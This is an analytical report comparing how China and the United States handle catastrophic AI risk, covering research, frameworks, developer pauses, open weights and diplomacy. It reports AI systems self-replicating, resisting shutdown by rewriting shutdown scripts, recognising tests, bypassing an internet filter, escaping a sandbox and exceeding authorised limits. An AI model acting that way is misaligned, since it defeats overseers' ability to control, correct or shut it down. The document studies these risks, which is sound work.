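The best-known Chinese experiment on loss of control appears in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, published in December 2024 by Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai. It tested whether an AI system could make a working copy of itself without human help. Such a system is harder to shut down, because switching off one copy leaves the others running.

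The team used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. It connected each to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. It then told the system to replicate itself and did not intervene after that. A trial counted as a success only if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. The systems worked around obstacles such as missing software. In a further test, the team found that a system could use self-replication to avoid being shut down.

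The result is alarming mainly because both models were well behind the best of their time and anyone could download them. In a 2025 follow-up, 11 of the 32 systems the group tested could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

But the experiment shows that the systems could copy themselves, not that they were inclined to, since the researchers told them to do it. The task was also easier than a real escape, because the model's files were within reach and nobody was defending the computer. A model escaping from a company would have to steal its own weights, then find a machine with enough expensive chips to run them, and keep its owners from noticing. The paper's title overstates what five successes in ten laboratory trials show. The paper is still good evidence of attention to catastrophic risk in China, because a university team there chose a question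 that matters only if one takes loss of control seriously, and published an answer that reflected badly on a leading Chinese model.

A second Fudan paper, *Evaluation Faking* (2025), studied whether models notice that they are being tested. The team reported in the first version that models with a basic memory were 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and scored 19 per cent higher on safety. TC260 described the same weakness in its Framework the following year.

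### What remains concentrated in the United States

Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in July 2026. The Chinese researchers' slides cited earlier work by METR, Redwood Research and Palisade Research in the United States, and by Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute in Britain. A large Chinese technology company told him that it used an AI agent to read the American safety debate every day and write a report on it. He found no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch.

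The agenda therefore still comes largely from abroad, which makes it harder to infer what Chinese researchers worry about from what they publish. A Chinese group that publishes on deception a year after a British one may share the worry, or it may have picked a subject that is popular at international conferences. Influence runs both ways, however. At an event around Shanghai's World AI Conference, Labenz saw a talk on confining a model's dangerous knowledge to parts that its developer could later remove. The work closely resembled research that the American company AE Studio had just done with Anthropic.

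Research that requires access to the internals of a leading American model is the hardest to do in China. Anthropic's staff can train a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and look for the deception in its internal activity, but professors in Beijing and Boston alike have to use open models. The nonprofit Redwood Research did much to develop another field, AI control, the study of how a developer could use a model safely even if the model were working against it. ChinaTalk argues that such nonprofits let young researchers spend years on ideas that neither the government nor a large company considers important yet. In China, similar work takes place mostly at universities and state laboratories, where researchers have to consider their careers.

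### What surveys of researchers show

The largest survey of AI researchers' views on catastrophe is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause such an outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way of reaching the first, so it cannot be more likely. Even though different people answered each version, the gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate.

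These medians pool researchers from all countries, so they cannot show whether Chinese researchers are more worried than American ones. Comparing separate national surveys could also mislead. If a Chinese survey used one version of the question and an American survey used the other, the wording alone could make the answers differ by a factor of two.

Grace's earlier survey, from 2016, did divide researchers by region, but it was about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers from Asia expected this in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. People who expect powerful AI sooner have more reason to worry about it soon, but they may also be more enthusiastic about it. The survey grouped researchers by where they took their first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate working at Google in California counted as Asian. It is also ten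 years old and had only 352 respondents.

Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. He had not read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario of AI escaping control, and called it "too political". One conversation is no substitute for a survey, but it suggests that even researchers who spend their working lives on AI safety might give a low probability, or none, if a survey asked them for one.

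### Warnings by leading scientists

Three Chinese scientists appear in almost every account of their country's concern about AI. The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that Andrew Yao considered AI a greater existential risk to humans than nuclear or biological weapons, and that Xue Lan was among those who think it may threaten the human race. Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing safety institute, signed a one-sentence American statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction because people had not found a way to protect themselves from AI exploiting their weaknesses. China's ambassador gave a considerably milder warning at the same meeting, comparing AI to a runaway horse.

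Others have addressed Party audiences, which may matter more for policy. In late 2023 the computer scientist Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. According to Concordia AI, he wrote that artificial general intelligence could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute that works on such systems, spoke to delegates of the country's top political advisory body about loss of control, and also about China's competitive advantages. Neither man asked China to stop developing these systems.

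Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings since October 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings. The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced the most specific text. The participants agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval and help;
- seeking power;
- helping people build weapons of mass destruction;
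- carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- deceiving its developers or regulators.

Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in a personal capacity. The group also wanted governments to register models above a certain capability and a third of all spending on AI research to go to safety and governance. In China, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and others supported minimums of 10 to 20 per cent. Participants at later meetings in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025 called for emergency plans, for developers to prove a model is safe before deploying it, and for ways to verify that everyone respects the red lines. The title of the Fudan group's paper refers to the first red line, which, according to the group, two systems had already crossed nine months after the Beijing meeting.

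A long list of joint statements can exaggerate how many people support them, because the same people may sign several. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, co-wrote a 2023 paper on managing AI risks with the Canadian scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. All three also sit on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on research priorities that followed a meeting in May. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia's Brian Tse are also members, so five of the 14 work at Chinese organisations. Yao and Xue are also prominent in CnAISDA. Four documents with these names on them are evidence of the views of one well-connected circle, which Concordia itself calls small but influential. The Singapore committee members sign as individuals, and their views do not bind their employers.

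Bengio and Hinton are probably the most quoted scientists on AI catastrophe, but their views may not represent those of American researchers. Both work in Canada, and some prominent researchers in the United States think the danger is greatly exaggerated.

### What it costs to speak out

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that employees of AI companies signed after the Hugging Face attack, is the largest public warning by people who build AI systems. It is better evidence than a statement by professors, because the signatories asked for something that could slow their employers and reduce the value of their own shares. Signing became less risky once OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, since their employees no longer had to defy them to sign it.

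Dividing the signatures by country would not give a fair comparison. Many researchers in American laboratories grew up or studied in China, so counting by workplace and by nationality would give different totals. The letter about pacing asked the American government to act, so people working in China had less reason to sign it. Signing would also have inconvenienced their employers and contradicted state media, which dismissed Dario Amodei's own call for slower development in September. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst who discussed the reaction in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks China takes the risks seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem.

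Chinese employees also have fewer safe ways to report concerns. Colville found that many Chinese AI companies have no whistleblower policy and withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. If a company can't easily publish a list of bugs, its engineers are unlikely to publish warnings about its next model. The silence of Chinese laboratory staff is therefore weak evidence of what they think.

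In both China and the United States, some warnings about AI are risky for the speaker and others are not. Because Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, a Chinese professor who repeats the point risks nothing and may win a grant. It would be risky to say that a named company is reckless, or that China should slow down on its own. In the United States, as ChinaTalk points out, someone who worries about AI can make a well-paid career of it, so general warnings carry little risk there too. The best evidence of what researchers in either country believe is what they say against their own government, employer or sponsors, and the published Chinese record contains few such statements.

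### Public opinion

Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans, but the polls that show this did not cover catastrophe. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China and 39 per cent in the United States said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and well-off than the country's population. Pew found in June 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Tse also discussed both optimism and real anxiety about jobs in China on The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. There is only weak evidence about Chinese views on loss of control. The state-backed news outlet The Paper found in March 2024 that 63 per cent of its respondents thought AI's continued development might lead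 to loss of control, but more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and Concordia notes that the meaning of "loss of control" was unclear. This finding is compatible with the Ipsos result, because people can like current AI products and still think that future systems might become uncontrollable.

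## What American and Chinese developers test, publish and withhold

Developers know more about their own models than anyone else, and they decide what to test for, what to publish and whether to hold a model back. The leading American companies began publishing policies on catastrophic risk in 2023. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Chinese developers published much less, but in the second half of 2026 several delayed or weakened models that were good at hacking, and in December DeepSeek set out the conditions under which it might withhold a model's weights.

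### How a frontier safety framework works

In a frontier safety framework, a developer names levels of dangerous ability, explains how it will test for them, and states which safeguards each level requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early American examples. In each, the developer promised tests designed to reveal a model's full abilities, and set conditions for halting development if its safeguards were inadequate. At least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

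The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". For cyberattacks, a model is High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tests models with automated tasks and closer study by experts, an internal group reviews the results, and the company's leaders decide how to proceed. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company.

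OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity capability, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It classified the model as Critical on September 1, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. The version it then released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities.

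Crossing the threshold therefore changed what OpenAI sold. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judged its own results and can rewrite the policy. The framework also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside one of OpenAI's cyber tests.

### Chinese frameworks and promises

The closest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 and updated a year later. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. In biology, according to Zhang and colleagues, a model crosses the red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Developers check for this with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical laboratory research. A model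 that approaches the yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses the red line may face limits on its release or further development.

The laboratory tested recent models against these lines in 2025 and found that none crossed a red line in any of seven areas, including deception and self-replication. Half a year earlier, the team at Fudan University had announced that two weaker models had crossed the red line on self-replication. The two groups probably define that line differently, so readers need to know the definition to interpret a report that a model crossed it.

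OpenAI's policy applies to OpenAI itself, whereas Concordia and the laboratory offered theirs as an example for other developers and cannot make Alibaba or Moonshot follow it.

Many more Chinese companies have signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body that works closely with CAICT. Seventeen firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Z.ai, endorsed them in December 2024. As Concordia AI summarised the text, the companies promised to:

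- give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- test their models rigorously, for example by red-teaming;
- protect their data better;
- secure their software and hardware;
- be more open and allow outside oversight;
- do research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots.

CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples of how to assess risk. The July 2025 version of the commitments added a promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", and Zhang and colleagues count five new companies among its signatories. But a company can keep all these promises without saying what test result would stop it from releasing a model. The commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, which three Chinese firms have signed, put more emphasis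 on such thresholds.

DeepSeek went further on December 3, 2026, when it published a risk-management framework with conditions for future releases, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing the weights, it plans to test the model without the filters of its online service, since a downloaded copy does not include them.

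DeepSeek sorts models into three tiers by how close they come, in each risk area, to the most advanced systems available. It may withhold the weights of a top-tier model unless its analysis ends with an "internally documented" safety margin, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, so outsiders may never see the margin. This policy deals directly with the main danger of open weights, which most American frameworks hardly need to consider because the companies keep their best weights private. DeepSeek also wrote that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and it did not withdraw any existing model.

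The policy is the clearest example from a Chinese company. Other Chinese developers restricted particular models in 2026, but those decisions do not show how the companies will handle later models.

### What outsiders find

Companies may test their models without publishing the results. DeepSeek reportedly did so in 2025, checking its models for self-replication and hacking, according to Zhang and colleagues. Published safety tests are rare in China. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which found them for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The count probably includes many small variants that nobody would expect a company to test for catastrophic risk. Measuring the gap between China and the United States would also require an American figure calculated the same way.

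The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on what they do and disclose. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta received a D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Alibaba Cloud received a D−. xAI and Meta therefore scored much closer to the Chinese companies than to the three leading American ones. No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risk. The grades predate DeepSeek's framework and the American pauses.

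Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same benchmarks on models from 15 developers in several countries. Its risk index combines how capable a model is at dangerous tasks with how well its safeguards hold. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's report for the third quarter of 2025. Over a year, the highest index of any model rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures track the highest index so far, so a single high-risk model can raise them. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined.

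Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, by the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse had improved while safety related to loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous requests and teach a model to refuse them, but resistance to shutdown may appear only in the middle of a long task. Customers and regulators also ask companies about hacking, but few ask whether a model will resist shutdown.

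In August, three weeks after launching a new version of the platform, Concordia announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from new tests.

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on November 26. DeepSeek commissioned it for a fee agreed in advance and had no say over the findings. The testers used the same kind of online access as customers. They tested the model with and without guardrails (extra filters around the model) and compared the results with those of an earlier version, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

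| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target alone |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory problems and with reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less about hazardous compounds than the strongest model tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to detect than its predecessor; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less often than the other models |
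| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases, or 12% with guardrails |

The model was less capable in all five areas than the best closed and open models. Its safeguards were weaker than one might expect from its limited abilities. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

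A second Chinese company, Fangcun AI, found similar behaviour in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. In October, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after receiving a warning, according to Ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג* (2026), an Israeli news report. When the testers told it explicitly to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. The researchers thought the model's drive to finish its work could outweigh caution. This explanation is less alarming than a wish to survive, but an operator may not have time to add an explicit instruction in an emergency.

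Both groups also noticed that the models often recognised that they were being tested. The true rate of shutdown resistance could therefore be higher or lower than 40 per cent, and Concordia itself advises treating the result with caution.

American companies have used outside testers for longer than Chinese ones. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. In China, much of the public evidence comes from Concordia, which advises companies, helped to write the Shanghai framework and now sells tests to DeepSeek. Concordia did publish the shutdown result, which counts in its favour, but more independent testers would make the Chinese record easier to trust.

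### Acts that cost something

A developer gives up more by stopping work than by writing a policy, because competitors can use the time to catch up. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

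OpenAI paused work on its models again in September. On September 20, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

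The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of the four. The August pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own agents, so fear of lawsuits and regulators could explain them. Astra failed a private test, and OpenAI could have sold it without disclosing the failure. OpenAI still had a commercial motive to hold it back, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the reason it reportedly gave concerns loss of control, and no comparable Chinese case is public. These decisions also show that companies follow their written promises only loosely. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February but paused anyway in August.

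The Chinese restrictions mostly concern hacking. Z.ai announced on August 14 that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and would let only selected security partners use the model in the meantime. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. In Z.ai's own comparisons, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks.

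The two-week delay was short, but it let the partners look for flaws before anyone could download the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking. The American companies can also tighten their rules later if they discover a problem. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

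Other Chinese developers reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in late October that Moonshot had done this with its Kimi models, and Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with weaker offensive skills. This is a better safeguard for open-weight models than teaching them to refuse, because users can remove refusals fairly easily but need data and computing power to restore a missing skill. It also makes the models less useful to customers than refusal training does, because the same skill helps customers find flaws in their own software.

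ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia reported in October, is weaker evidence than any of these decisions. The department costs money, but unless it can delay a product, it doesn't show that ByteDance is willing to give something up for safety. There is no public evidence that it has that power.

### The dispute over open weights

American critics of Chinese open-weight models make two kinds of argument, and only one concerns catastrophic risk. In *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report assessing seven Chinese developers, Remler (2026) argues that their models can already contribute to cyberattacks and may help with biological weapons, and that open release makes these abilities available to anyone. He also warns of censorship, espionage and dependence on Chinese technology. In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China scholar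 Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on. That is a good reply to fears about data going to China, but it doesn't address bioweapons, because terrorists could run the model on their own server.

Supporters of open weights say that outsiders can inspect the models, adapt them and use them for defence, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July attack. Researchers can also run tests without the company's permission, including tests it would rather avoid. But this scrutiny does less good when a released model can't be recalled, because developers can fix the problems only in the next version.

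They also argue that Chinese open models trail the best closed ones. If the most capable American model finds a dangerous flaw in January and an open model can exploit it in July, defenders have had six months to repair it. Remler would instead measure risk by what a model can do in absolute terms, because a model that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if a better one exists.

The two sides disagree about how much an open model adds to what an attacker could already get. The lag argument, that closed models give early warning of what open models will later be able to do, is strong where the warning leads to a lasting repair, as with a software flaw. It is much weaker for biology, where there may be no equivalent of a patch. An attacker may also get little use from a more advanced closed model, because its owner watches for abuse and can close the account. An open model six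 months behind can therefore add risk even if it has no new capabilities. The lag has also become less reliable, if Z.ai's scores on CyberGym are right.

The size of some models offers some protection against misuse for now. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. That would hinder a lone amateur, but a criminal group could rent enough machines. Smaller models also keep improving, and Z.ai has released the weights of one with 320 billion parameters, GLM-5.3 Flash.

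Commercial interests affect the debate over open models in both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions on Chinese developers are "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations replied with a letter against broad limits on open models, as Lawfare reports. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models. In China, Moonshot's researchers favoured open release while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model, according to technicians quoted in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. A Chinese company that stops publishing weights may therefore be protecting its income. Its decision is evidence of concern about risk only if the company links it to a dangerous ability, as DeepSeek's policy does.

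The Chinese government has so far allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* sees signs that China may in the future grade such models by risk, leaving ordinary ones open and restricting the most dangerous.

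### Less concern, or less to be concerned about

American companies have generally been the first to build models with dangerous abilities. A Chinese developer may test less because it is careless or because its model is not yet capable enough to cause concern. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating. Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", he said, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

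Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023, and DeepSeek published its own about three years later. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind American models, so the gap in ability accounts for less than a quarter of the delay. Even this rough estimate is high, because the American companies wrote their policies for models that did not yet exist.

The capability gap explains withheld releases much better. About six months after OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in cybersecurity, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. CAISI had found that Z.ai's previous model matched an American one released six months earlier. Z.ai therefore seems to have become cautious about hacking when its models reached roughly the same ability as OpenAI's had. One pair of companies doesn't establish a rule, but it shows why it is fairer to compare developers' behaviour at the same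 level of ability than on the same date.

The weakness of Chinese models is becoming less valid as an excuse for doing less about loss of control. The Korea Times, citing the American company Frontier Security, reports that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a cyber test. The Standard, apparently describing the same episode, attributes the sandbox to Britain's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a company paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". If model capability alone explained the difference between the countries, Chinese developers should begin pausing training over such behaviour in early 2027, six to eight months after the American companies did.

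Interviews suggest that priorities differ as well. In conversations at the Shanghai conference in July, Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). He spoke to them before most of that autumn's restrictions, so his account may be out of date on hacking.

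Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make the problem worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. That is plausible, since realistic tests require agents to run for hours. But testing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so a company that can train a frontier model normally has enough computing power to test whether it resists being shut down. The laboratories also want the chips for training, which gives them a strong reason to present their request as a safety measure.

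## What the two governments have agreed, and what it shows of their intentions

The United States and China have agreed on very few sentences about AI, none of which binds a developer. These sentences are useful for comparing the two governments because both were answering the same question at the same time. Between 2023 and 2026, the two governments moved from a general warning about catastrophe to a promise to alert each other to serious incidents. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the alert channel was working.

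### From Bletchley to Lima

On November 1, 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States and China endorsed a declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident, and mentioned that it is difficult to keep such models in line with human intent. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and the American delegation included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. However, the text had to suit 28 governments and committed them to little except more meetings.

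Two weeks later Biden and Xi agreed in California to start government talks on AI. Officials held the only round in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from the state planning commission. The two governments issued no joint statement. According to their separate accounts, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese AI.

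AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) nevertheless credits the Geneva talks with the agreement that followed. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the most specific limit on AI that leaders of both countries have accepted in writing. But it covers only the decision to launch, not the use of AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response. A president with four minutes to act on a confident AI warning or recommendation may have no real control over the decision.

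The Lima statement required nothing new of the United States, which had already adopted the same rule for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. China conceded slightly more by accepting a sentence that American officials had been asking for. Neither country can check whether the other is following the rule.

### Two years without talks

After Geneva, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until May 2026. For much of that time, the United States was less willing than China to do so. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said he had not come to talk about safety, and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for the government talks to resume, and a month later in Munich, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to AI Safety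 in China.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. The ministry gave no agenda, and Bessent gave only a narrow one, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested something broader when he said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

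Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. On Sunday, September 20, he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, covers AI in one sentence at the end, which says the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

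The negotiators have changed since Geneva. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and far outranks Yang Tao, so a promise from him carries more weight. But he and Bessent are trade negotiators, and they were discussing AI alongside tariffs and farm purchases, so a trade dispute, over soybeans for example, could now delay talks about AI agents escaping human control.

### The two texts of September

Xi came to Washington later that week, and both governments published the results on September 25 and 26. The table compares the foreign ministry's wording, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, with the White House fact sheet, described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

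| | Chinese foreign ministry | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "China-US AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to AI | Risks and benefits related to SI |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents |
| Next exchange | In November | By November |
| Agreement on terms | None mentioned | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |

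The texts describe the same agreement except in the last row. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". Both texts would allow a full day of talks about chatbots alone, though a reader who sees only the American text might think the two powers had agreed to negotiate about machines more intelligent than people.

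In the passages on the dialogue, neither government mentioned loss of control, weapons or any limit on developers. "Benefits" appears as prominently as "risks", which suits China's wish to discuss access to technology.

On September 28, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether China now accepted the narrower American approach. He answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. Sputnik's Chinese service, in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), adds that he was willing to keep talking to the Americans. The ministry also called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

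### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Bessent set out the American agenda on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents.

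In a May interview, Bessent talked mostly about non-state actors. His agenda had grown considerably by September, when he told CNBC that he wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). When CNBC asked about the attack on Hugging Face, which had happened between the two interviews, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible, not "a bunch of agents".

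Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and discussed AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. These rules differ, since the first would require a person to approve a drone's choice of target, and the second perhaps only the operation as a whole.

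Bessent is also the only source for the rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. In Xinhua's version, given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, as he has said many times. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, found no mention of military limits in the Chinese ministry's account. The Lima statement of 2024 covers less, but both governments published it, so it is better evidence of an agreement.

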